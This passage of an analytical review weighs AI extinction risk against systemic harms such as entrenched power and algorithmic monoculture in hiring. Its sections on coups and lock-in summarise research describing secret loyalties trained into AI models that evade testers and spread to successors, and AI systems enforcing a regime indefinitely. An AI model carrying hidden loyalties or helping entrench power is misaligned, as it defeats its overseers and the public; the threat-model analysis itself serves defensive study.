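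Some philosophers allow weaker complaints to add up if they are close enough in strength to the strongest one. Curran's test is whether a person could refuse to bear the smaller harm when bearing it would spare someone else the larger one. In one example, Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road, and there is a tiny chance that a car will kill Harry if he crosses. He ought to cross, so complaints about tiny risks don't count against a likely death. But if one crossing in a hundred were fatal, many people would excuse Harry for staying where he was. On this view, a programme that lowered everyone's risk of death by one percentage point might have 8 billion complaints in its favour, all of which count.

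Curran also raises an objection to her own argument. In her example, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in a city. The government can either protect them with an expensive engineering project or pay to treat one dying patient, Donald. The project would save 5,000 lives on average, but contractualism seems to require treating Donald. Curran admits that this is hard to accept. She answers that a government that protects many towns over many years can expect to save somebody, and that measures such as evacuation plans work reliably in a disaster. She thinks catastrophic-risk work is different because nobody can reliably control the far future.

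That answer is convincing about the distant future but less so about the next ten years. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, which Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, may be more like planning an evacuation than trying to influence the distant future. Curran ends her 2022 paper by suggesting that perhaps no moral theory can both forbid trading a life for many trivial benefits and allow people to guard against catastrophes.

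Contractualism also gives only partial support to people who worry about systemic harm. If AI makes 300 million people slightly less able to trust the news, each has only a small complaint, and contractualists cannot add those complaints together either. The theory favours people with a great deal to lose as individuals, such as someone who goes to prison because of a faulty facial match. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* concludes that contractualism favours funding the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides bed nets, a conclusion that supports neither side of the AI debate.

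### Known victims and statistical ones

Present harms often have identifiable victims, which a future catastrophe does not yet have. Curran adapts an example from the philosopher Norman Daniels to test whether this matters. A doctor has five doses of a medicine. Bernard is ill and will almost certainly die unless he gets all five. The doctor could instead protect five healthy people with one dose each. Exactly one of them will otherwise develop the fatal disease, but nobody knows which. Bernard has the strongest claim if we compare each person's prospects, because the others each face only a one-in-five risk. If we compare outcomes, the two choices are equal, since each saves one life.

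Bernard's claim to the medicine weakens as the number of other people it could save grows. If it could protect 5,000 people, of whom 1,000 would otherwise die, few would still give it to him. A preference for known victims might therefore decide close cases, but it cannot support ranking systemic harms above catastrophic ones unless the expected number of deaths from catastrophe is fairly small.

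Most victims of systemic harm are statistical too, because nobody can trace the harm to one system or event. A young person shut out of a profession may not know that AI was the reason. The preference for Bernard is a reason to compensate people the police have wrongly arrested, but it gives little support to competition policy or a free press.

### Wrongs that someone is committing now

People who wrong others have a special duty to stop and make amends. A driver who knocks down a cyclist has to stop and help, even if the driver could do more good by spending the afternoon raising money for a hospital. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* was written by human-rights advocates who have worked since the mid-2010s to expose harms from facial recognition, which they say fall disproportionately on marginalised groups, and from algorithms that assess risk in criminal justice. A police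 force that arrests the wrong people because of such a tool owes them a remedy, however high the estimated risk of extinction.

This argument depends less on the probability of catastrophe than the other justice-based arguments do. But it concerns what wrongdoers owe, and doesn't settle where a government or charity that had no part in the wrong should spend its next pound. It also applies better to surveillance and discrimination than to inequality, which often has no identifiable culprit. Monoculture is difficult for the same reason, since its burdens can fall on a few people even though each employer has only bought an ordinary product.

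The argument can also support preventing catastrophe. If a company builds a system that could kill everyone, it exposes living people to that danger now, without their consent. Lazar and colleagues ask whether a democratic majority anywhere wants highly advanced AI, and that question is as awkward for companies that take extinction seriously as for those that don't. But motorists also expose pedestrians to some danger without wronging them, so whether a company is wronging people in this way again depends on how probable the catastrophe is.

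### Who sets the agenda

Other critics ask who chose the priorities. Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, raised this question in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), published in *Science*. They observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They argued that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies institutions and users along with the software, can limit "current and potential dangers". Since they want to limit both kinds of danger, they argue more for changing how people work on AI safety than for putting systemic harms first.

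The complaint about representation has some support. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe how a community with ties to effective altruism came to dominate discussion of AI regulation through career advice, forecasting, prizes and work with the media. Their study is included in *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), a reading list from the research institute Data & Society. According to a workshop summary from Stanford Ethics in Society, community advocacy groups are missing from much AI safety work. People denied a loan or a job by an algorithm may know of harms that a small circle of researchers would overlook. That is a reason to give them a say, however likely extinction is, but they might not choose to put present harms first, since they too would die in a catastrophe.

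Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority). According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they trace the drive to build human-level AI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They argue that the eugenics movement's prejudices remain widespread among people trying to build such AI, leading to systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that these people avoid accountability by talking about "safety". Crary (2023), in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, objects that longtermists are "shockingly dismissive" of hazards that could kill huge numbers of people soon without threatening humanity's survival.

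Crary's objection is fair against anyone who counts only extinction, and it doesn't depend on a probability estimate. Gebru and Torres's historical account is weaker evidence for the ranking, because where a belief came from doesn't show whether it is true.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan doubts that the TESCREAL label explains anything. The label covers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction for more than a decade and wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up.

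Part of this dispute is about the word "safety". Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair are different projects and need different names. He suspects that some people broaden the term to stop work on preventing extinction. Nelson replied that the term had always been broad and that the British government was narrowing it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) recommends judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits. That standard rules out both dismissing work on bias as marginal and ranking a whole class of harms first without comparing their merits.

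### Replies on behalf of people alive today

People who work on catastrophe can accept much of this and still defend their work. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) still believes the argument from future generations but no longer likes using it in public. He thinks it is simpler to stress that AI might kill people alive today, and their families, within years. He also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Geoffrey Hinton selectively. They quoted him calling the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat than discrimination, but left out the end of his sentence, where he said that discrimination was already happening and needed urgent attention.

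In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley agree with critics that the longtermist argument goes too far, because it implies that people today should make extreme sacrifices to protect the future, and a democratic government cannot act on that. Their own cost-benefit case counts only what living citizens would pay to reduce catastrophic risk, so objections to longtermism do not apply to it. A critic has to argue instead that the risk is small or that the proposed measures would not reduce it much.

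It is easier to show that a government should spend more on preventing catastrophe than to show that this work should come first. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* argues that without concern for future generations, existential risk may not deserve priority over global health work or smaller catastrophes.

Häggström also questions whether concern about extinction takes attention away from present injustices. He cites a review by Grunewald, who found that attention and resources for AI ethics appeared to grow during 2023, after extinction risk made headlines. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for tackling the problems that AI ethicists study. Häggström considers neither study conclusive. Both also deal with attention and support more than with how to divide a fixed budget, and a government with money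 for only one programme would still have to choose.

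## Whether entrenched power is as irreversible as extinction

The technologist who replied to Lazar and colleagues in 2023 put extinction first because it is permanent, while societies have recovered from a great deal of injustice. This argument works only if people can always undo entrenched power, which some who worry about systemic harm doubt. Butterick, for example, warns that AI could push liberal democracy irreversibly into some other political order.

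### What it is worth to keep a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) explains why irreversibility should affect a decision. Someone who expects to learn more later has a reason to delay an irreversible step, even if they are not especially cautious. Economists call the benefit of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and there is a chance to learn.

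Suppose a government can flood a valley to make a reservoir. The reservoir would be worth £30 million in the first decade and £50 million in the second. The untouched valley would be worth £20 million in the first decade. In the second, it would be worth £80 million if a plant that grows there yields a new drug and £10 million if not. The two outcomes are equally likely, and botanists will know in ten years whether the plant yields the drug.

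| Plan | First decade | Second decade, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood the valley now | £30m | £50m | £80m |
| Decide now never to flood it | £20m | £45m | £65m |
| Wait ten years, then decide | £20m | £65m | £85m |

If the government had to make a permanent decision today, it should flood the valley. Waiting is better still, even though it costs £10 million in the first decade, because the government can find out whether the plant is useless and flood the valley only if it is. If the government could drain the reservoir and restore the valley for free, it should flood at once, since it would gain £95 million on average and could still correct a mistake.

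Extinction would end people's ability to learn and choose, so preventing it keeps other choices open, including how to share wealth. A country with high inequality can still raise taxes or change its labour laws. Other things being equal, quasi-option value therefore favours work to prevent extinction over work on harms that people can later reverse.

But the argument still depends on a probability. If the chance of finding a drug were 10% instead of 50%, waiting would be worth only £73 million, and the government should flood the valley now. Waiting is the better choice only if the chance is above one in three. Precautions can also have irreversible costs, as the OECD points out, because equipment built for one purpose may be useless for anything else. And *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some of the conclusions change when development is a matter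 of degree, as AI development is.

### How past regimes ended

Many dictatorships have fallen because the people they relied on stopped obeying. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the East German security forces let them pass. Free elections followed within six months. In August 1991, a hardline coup in Moscow collapsed in three days after soldiers and KGB special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament.

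Some regimes ended when the ruler died or a foreign army won. Spain held free elections less than two years after Franco's death, and the Allies destroyed Nazi Germany after 12 years. But a ruler's death does not always end a regime. The Kim family has governed North Korea since 1948 and has twice passed power from father to son.

Entrenched power could become permanent only if AI blocked all of these routes. Research on how AI might do this is theoretical, so it can show that permanence is possible but not how likely it is.

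### How a small group could seize power

A traditional coup needs thousands of helpers, any of whom might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes how AI could remove the need for their cooperation.

The process starts when AI systems become good enough to replace soldiers, officials and engineers. A head of state could then staff the army and civil service with systems that obey one person instead of the law. Or someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into its models. If testers missed it and those models helped to build their successors, the loyalty could spread to later systems, including military ones. A small group might also have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. In each case, one person or a small group could take over without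 persuading many people to join them.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, sharing access to the most powerful systems, and setting rules against using AI for coups. Shared access matters because safety rules that restrict AI to a few people could make a coup easier.

If they are right, a crowd like the one in Leipzig might face machines that would fire on it. That would make a dictatorship harder to overthrow from within. But the dictator would still grow old and have foreign rivals, so such machines alone would not make a successful coup in one country permanent.

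### How a regime could last indefinitely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) consider permanence in *AGI and Lock-In*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially any mental work that people can. *What is lock-in?*, a survey of definitions, quotes Finnveden's test, under which a feature of the world is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time.

Rulers would begin by building their aims into an AI system. People's values drift from one generation to the next, but computers can copy digital information exactly and correct errors in it. The regime could store copies in many places, so no single fire or attack would destroy them all. If later systems disagreed about how to apply the aims to a new situation, they could reload the original system and ask it. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares this to calling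 up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to settle what the US Constitution means. Other AI systems would then enforce the answer. Since digital minds do not age, the regime would not have to risk passing power to a successor.

Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that such an institution could last for millions, perhaps trillions, of years if it had overwhelming economic and military power. They claim only that the technology would make this possible, without predicting that anyone will do it.

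The condition about overwhelming power is hard to meet. A regime that controlled only one country could still lose a war, so it would need to dominate the world or make itself safe from attack. Its AI systems would also have to pursue their assigned aims reliably and forever. If they were misaligned, a dictator would have entrenched the AI's power instead of his own. Permanent human tyranny therefore depends on solving much of the alignment problem, which people who fear misalignment consider unsolved.

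Even a small yearly risk of collapse would keep entrenched power from being permanent. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year lasts 100 years on average and has less than a 1% chance of lasting 500. To last for millions of years, it would have to remove almost every weakness, including ones nobody has thought of.

A temporary dictatorship could lead to a permanent one. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* imagines a dictator who is secure for only ten years but uses them to find a way to rule for another 20. If AGI arrives during that time, the dictator could use it to stay in power indefinitely. On this account, the state of a country's democracy when AGI arrives could have much longer-lasting effects than any earlier change of government.

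### Losing control without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because both depend on people's work. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has to keep enough of them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

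If AI does more of this work, the second reason weakens. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less need to please its citizens, and workers whose labor is no longer needed have no leverage in a strike. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may also act on existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. For example, an advertising system that earns money by keeping people angry would get better at angering them.

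Losses in one area then cause losses in others. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them, and those laws increase their profits. Eventually, people might be unable to influence decisions or even secure the resources they need to live. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of influence "effectively irreversible" and regard it as an existential catastrophe.

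Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out resistance. He says that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. People act on what they expect. Customers who believe their bank will fail withdraw their money, which makes it fail, and people who expect AI to take their jobs may organise against it years before it can. Jedlička calls a sudden social upheaval of this kind a "social singularity" and thinks it could divert or reverse the trends that the gradual accounts project.

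His objection is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but it is weaker against the claim that disempowerment would be irreversible. AI might weaken strikes, votes and boycotts as means of influence, so resistance would have to succeed before people had lost too much of that influence. Jedlička also lists lock-in among the social processes he expects, so conflict over AI could lead to entrenched power as well as prevent it.

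### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative one begins with smaller harms that weaken society over time, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates the second kind with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Surveillance is everywhere, and fake material has become so common that few people trust the news. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust one another cannot organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

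Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. Her reply explains why a collapse might reach every country, but not why it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from COVID-19 within a few years, partly because connected countries could share vaccines and lend one another money.

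Jedlička's criticism is a little unfair to her. In her account, citizens do resist surveillance, but governments respond with more of it. She also allows for partial recoveries. Still, the outcome depends on her assumption that the harms grow faster than societies can repair them, and she acknowledges that researchers have yet to test this with simulations and historical data.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that their recommended change of focus roughly matches a move from decisive to accumulative risk. But Kasirzadeh doesn't share their ranking. She wants research on how social harms accumulate to get as much attention as research on superintelligence. She would also keep central controls on advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons, and add a network of bodies to watch for harms accumulating across sectors.

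*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026), by three computer scientists at Arizona State University, makes a related case from the history of social media. It describes someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who checked the answers one at a time would find nothing wrong. Over many conversations, though, the chatbot may learn which explanations the person likes and make other views harder to consider.

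Li and colleagues give three reasons why people underestimate such harms. No single event draws attention to them. Their cause is also hard to establish. For example, a chatbot may have made a person lonely, or the person may have turned to it because they were already lonely. Finally, these harms are harder to demonstrate than a dangerous answer, which anyone can copy and inspect, because researchers must decide what to measure, for how long and against what baseline.

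These difficulties bear on irreversibility because people are slow to correct a harm they haven't noticed. But the evidence so far is about individuals over a few weeks. Li and colleagues cite a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, in which the assigned type of chatbot and conversation made no significant difference to people's well-being. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but the heavier use may not have been the cause. These results don't suggest permanent damage to a society, and Li and colleagues say they do not rank accumulative harms above existential threats.

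### A dilemma for the ranking

A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever remove would, like extinction, count as an existential catastrophe under both Ord's and Bostrom's definitions. If AI can produce such a tyranny, the worst systemic harm is itself an existential risk, and proponents of the ranking cannot treat preventing it as an alternative to preventing existential catastrophe.

If AI cannot make power permanent, systemic harms remain distinct from existential ones, but irreversibility is then a reason to prioritise preventing extinction. This applies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who think systemic harms are unlikely to become existential. They cannot use irreversibility to defend ranking systemic harms first, but they can still argue that extinction is much less likely or much harder to prevent.

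*AI-Enabled Coups* and *AGI and Lock-In* both assume machines that can replace soldiers and officials almost completely. Anyone who expects AI to spread over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, would find it hard to argue that entrenched power is irreversible, because regimes would still need people for a long time, and those people could refuse to cooperate. Someone who does expect machines capable of supporting a permanent dictatorship also has more reason to worry about losing control of them.

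### Permanent losses short of catastrophe

The dilemma assumes that every harm is either existential or reversible. *Against Maxipok*, which summarises a longer essay by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, gives reasons to reject that assumption. "Maxipok" is Bostrom's principle that people who want to do good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The principle makes most sense if nearly all possible futures are either very good or almost worthless, a claim MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy.

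They consider several arguments for Dichotomy. One is that any society that survives will eventually discover what is valuable and pursue it. They reply that an immortal dictator might never learn this, or might not care. Another is that the best use of resources is so much better than any other that a future without it is worth almost nothing by comparison. But different groups may control different shares of the world's resources, and if only some of them choose the best use, the future will be neither excellent nor worthless.

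A hypothetical choice about world government illustrates how following Maxipok can lead to a worse expected outcome. Without a world government, there is a 1% chance that terrorists will wipe out humanity with a biological weapon. A world government would remove this risk but impose authoritarian rule forever, making the whole future 5% less valuable. If a free future is worth 100, the status quo is worth 99 on average and the world government is worth 95. Following Maxipok would still mean choosing the world government, because a 5% loss is not drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

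A third possibility, then, is that entrenched power is permanent without being existential, and that preventing it is sometimes better than preventing extinction. But on these figures, the world government would be the better choice if the chance of extinction were above 5% instead of 1%.

The argument also supports only part of the ranking. It applies to decisions with lasting effects, such as which values developers build into early AGI or whether powerful countries remain democratic. It is no special reason to prioritize job losses or polluted news unless they contribute to such lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi still regard work against existential risk as extremely valuable, and they want people who care about the far future to pursue other priorities as well.

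Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists AGI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power among the events that could have extremely long-lasting effects. It rejects the view that only extinction has lasting effects, which a sceptic might support by arguing that even world wars and dictatorships fade in importance over thousands of years. MacAskill and Assadi consider some form of lasting lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. Their estimate, like forecasts of extinction, is not based on a record of past cases.

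The dispute about permanence matters less to someone who counts only people now alive. A dictatorship that began today and lasted 80 years would outlive most of its present subjects, and whether it then collapsed or lasted another million years would make little difference to them. On this view, the chance of recovery in the distant future is a weak reason to consider extinction worse than tyranny, though extinction would still be worse for most people because it would kill them.

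## Experiments and audits on algorithmic monoculture

Researchers can test algorithmic monoculture directly with experiments, which they can't do for permanent tyranny. They give many systems the same applicants and count how many every system rejects.

Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply to the same five employers, each of which wrongly rejects 30% of them. If the employers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject a particular person is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so only two or three people are rejected by all five. If all five use one algorithm, they reject the same 300 people. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so an auditor who checked the employers one at a time would see no difference.

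Researchers call this "outcome homogenization", meaning that the same people receive the same bad decision everywhere. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure it by dividing the actual share of people who fail everywhere by the share that independent mistakes would produce. Independent mistakes would give a score of 1, while the shared algorithm in the example scores about 123.

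### When the number of jobs is fixed

The example leaves out that employers have a fixed number of jobs to fill. Suppose the five have 700 between them. With the shared algorithm, the 700 people who pass take the jobs and 300 go without. With independent mistakes, about 998 people pass at least one screening, but there are still only 700 jobs, so 300 again go without. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, use this reasoning to reject the most common objection to monoculture. On their view, monoculture changes who is left out, but not how many.

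The reasoning works only if employers fill their vacancies. If the five employers had 900 jobs and refused to lower their standards, the shared algorithm would leave 200 jobs empty and 200 more people out of work. Hedden and Raghavan accept this but see no evidence that monoculture would raise unemployment much. Their argument also applies better to hiring than to some other decisions. Diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't stop another from being diagnosed correctly, and a bank can often lend to one more reliable customer without turning anyone else away. In such cases the original figures of 0.24% and 30% are more accurate.

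*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with a fixed number of jobs, in which firms see only a rough estimate of each applicant's ability. When each firm makes its own estimate, an applicant needs only one that is high enough. The most able applicants are the most likely to get one, so when there are many firms, almost all the jobs go to them, provided that very large errors are rare. Under monoculture, all firms share one estimate, so an able applicant has only one chance and may lose the job to someone less able whose estimate happened to be higher.

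Applicants also gain from monoculture in two ways. In the model, anyone the shared algorithm favours gets offers from every firm, so every successful applicant gets their first choice. Sending many applications also helps less, because each one leads to the same answer. That reduces the advantage of people who can afford to apply everywhere, which matters most in university admissions, where applying can be expensive.

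One remaining worry is that the same people will lose year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work, and that separate algorithms might also reject the same people every year. This is a fair answer if the algorithm assesses only skills, but a weaker one if it counts long unemployment against applicants, because an unlucky rejection then makes the next one more likely at every employer at once.

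### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Monoculture can hurt employers too. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that firms can all have good reason to adopt a more accurate algorithm and yet hire worse candidates as a result.

In an invented example, two firms each want to hire one person from a pool with one outstanding candidate and many ordinary ones. Each firm's own recruiters have a 60% chance of spotting her, and an algorithm that either firm can buy has an 80% chance. A recruiter or algorithm that misses her ranks her last. A coin toss decides which firm hires first. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

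| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both buy it. Each firm's chance of hiring her then falls from 42% to 40%, and the chance that either hires her falls from 84% to 80%, because when the algorithm misses her, both firms miss her. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, under fairly general conditions, an algorithm with this effect exists for any level of human accuracy.

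The loss is probably modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large it can be in one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to gravely threaten overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm could combine the estimates of many. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, this did slightly better than letting every firm judge for itself, though they are unsure whether anyone could build such an algorithm in practice.

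Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the danger that a shared system stops learning. If a recruitment site shows employers only the candidates who look best so far, it may never collect the evidence that would correct a mistakenly low rating. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulation, 1,000 people chose in turn between two options of unknown quality. The group failed more often to identify the better option when everyone could see all earlier results than when people were split into separate groups that did not share results.

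These losses affect the economy as a whole, through somewhat weaker hires, and few people would rank them above a catastrophe. The case for prioritizing monoculture therefore rests mainly on what happens to the people who are rejected everywhere, and on whether the same people keep being rejected.

### How often different systems make the same mistakes

Most employers do not use exactly the same algorithm, so the harm from monoculture depends largely on how similar the mistakes of different systems are. In a 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues trained groups of simple models on German credit records and US census data. The models in each group learned either from the same records or from different records drawn from the same source. Sharing records generally made the models fail the same people more often, although their accuracy hardly changed. The effect was stronger for individuals than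 for racial groups, so a check for racial bias could miss it.

Sharing a large general-purpose model had less consistent effects. For photographs of faces, classifiers built on a shared model had fewer failures in common than classifiers trained from scratch. This suggests that more sharing does not always increase the number of people whom every system fails.

Commercial systems also fail on the same inputs. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) used an audit of nine products from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The products judged the mood of a text, recognised emotions in faces or identified spoken commands. On one set of faces, three products had error rates of 28%, 34% and 39%. All three were wrong about the same 15% of the faces, compared with the less than 4% expected if their errors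 had been independent.

Improvements did little for the people whom every product failed. When one product got better, on average only 10% of its newly correct answers were in cases that the other two had got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of its earlier mistakes. In one year, Amazon's product corrected 303 of its mistakes about a set of reviews, and in each case at least one rival had already been right.

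People also make shared mistakes. Toups and colleagues compared AI systems with dermatologists and found that the doctors' results coincided even more than the systems'. An algorithm should therefore be compared with the people it replaces, whose judgments are not independent either. However, the systems agreed with one another more on images of darker skin, while the doctors showed no such difference.

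The problem persists with language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Part of the gap may be because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if different companies had built them. Better models may therefore make monoculture worse even if no company gains a monopoly.

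Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rate 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions. In their simulation, 20 firms hired for the same job and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people were probably unsuitable for the job, so error doesn't explain the whole gap.

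When the researchers limited each firm to one hire, the results matched several of Peng and Garg's predictions. Successful applicants got jobs they liked more when all the firms used the same model. In that case, sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms chose at random. Firms did best with each company's latest model. Those models were more alike than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy mattered more to employers than variety did.

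### Audits of hiring

Two studies from 2026 come closer to the decisions that applicants face. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten language models, each in a base version trained only to predict text and a version trained further to follow instructions and be useful. They gave each model a job advertisement and two invented candidates and asked it which one to interview. Across 76 occupations, they changed one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age.

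The extra training made the models better at matching skills to jobs but also made their decisions more alike. The share of candidates rejected by every model rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of this rise may reflect sound judgement, because each model had to choose between two people, and any competent recruiter would turn down the weaker one.

The differences between demographic groups are harder to defend. After the extra training, the share of candidates whom every model rejected ranged from 12.2% in one group to 21.7% in another, although the researchers had given all the groups the same skills and job histories. Age accounted for most of the gap. The extra training made the models 3.6% less likely to choose older candidates, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten models. An older worker rejected by one prejudiced manager can apply elsewhere, but that helps less if most employers' software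 has the same bias.

That experiment used imaginary candidates, but *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 3.4 million real applicants to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that asks applicants to play online games measuring traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. Its algorithms then recommend some applicants to the employer. Employers usually reject the rest without a person looking at their applications.

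Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendations. The algorithms rejected about 42% of applications overall, so if their decisions had been independent, only about 3% of these people would have received none. Among those who applied for exactly ten positions, 4% received none, which was also more than chance would produce, but this was only about 21 of 522 people. Of all the applicants, 84% applied for just one position through pymetrics, so they could not have been rejected repeatedly in this dataset.

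To test whether this pattern is specific to algorithms from one supplier, Bommasani and colleagues examined an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants who failed everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is suggestive but weak, because the researchers had designed the applicants to be equally attractive, which left employers few differences in merit to agree about. Real applicants differ in ability, and sensible employers would agree about some of them even if they shared no software.

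Reused game results are another reason for repeated rejection in the pymetrics data, besides the algorithms. The company stored each person's results and used them again for up to 330 days, so one bad performance could hurt all of that person's applications during that time. If the stored results are the main cause, letting people retake the games might help more than giving employers a wider range of algorithms.

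Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Even the least successful applicant received 52 recommendations, but applicants could not know which positions those were for. To reduce their risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, they would have needed to apply for about 25 related positions, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

The evidence on race is stronger because it does not depend on a comparison with independent decisions. In about 11% of the positions, the algorithms recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths the rate of the most successful group, a gap large enough to prompt an investigation under US guidelines. Black applicants sent about a quarter of their applications to those positions. Pooling all the positions, as New York City's guidance on auditing hiring tools appears to allow, would have hidden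 the difference.

These studies leave little doubt that different systems often fail the same people, but they provide much less evidence that this harms those people's lives. Bommasani and colleagues do not know whom the employers finally hired, or whether the applicants who failed everywhere would have been good at the jobs. None of the studies tracks how long such people stayed out of work or how much income they lost. In the break-even formula, that loss counts towards H, the good that a programme against systemic harm would do. Researchers therefore know that monoculture has this effect but not how bad it is, unlike extinction, whose severity is clear but whose probability is unknown.

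An employment agency could supply the missing evidence by comparing the later earnings of people whom several algorithms had rejected with those of similar people who had narrowly passed one. A large difference would greatly strengthen the case for acting on monoculture. It would also show how unequally the harm is distributed, which matters to anyone who thinks a hundred people losing a month's pay is less bad than one person losing a career.

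### Similar answers to open questions

Monoculture may also affect what people write and think. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models. They converted each answer into a list of numbers to measure how close two answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

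Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores mean little without a suitable comparison, because two answers to the same question share a topic and a format and so score highly even if their ideas differ. In their test, 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas still scored above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues used as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original data passed that level two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains.

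The river also appeared in the re-examination, in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models. But answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and a change to the prompt made the answers more varied.

Neither study measured how varied people's own answers would have been. Kim and colleagues mention research by Wenger and Kenett, which found that language models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, some writers could ask a language model for story ideas. Readers rated their stories as more creative on average than those of writers without this help, but the stories were also more alike. Individual writers tended to benefit while the collection became less varied, much as both firms in the hiring example bought the algorithm and overlooked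 the same candidate.

None of this yet shows that public debate or culture has become poorer. A short story written for an experiment is weak evidence of what a society believes, and people can reject a model's suggestions. The writing experiments count for less in the ranking than the hiring data, because a rejection obviously harms a particular person.

### Failing at the same time

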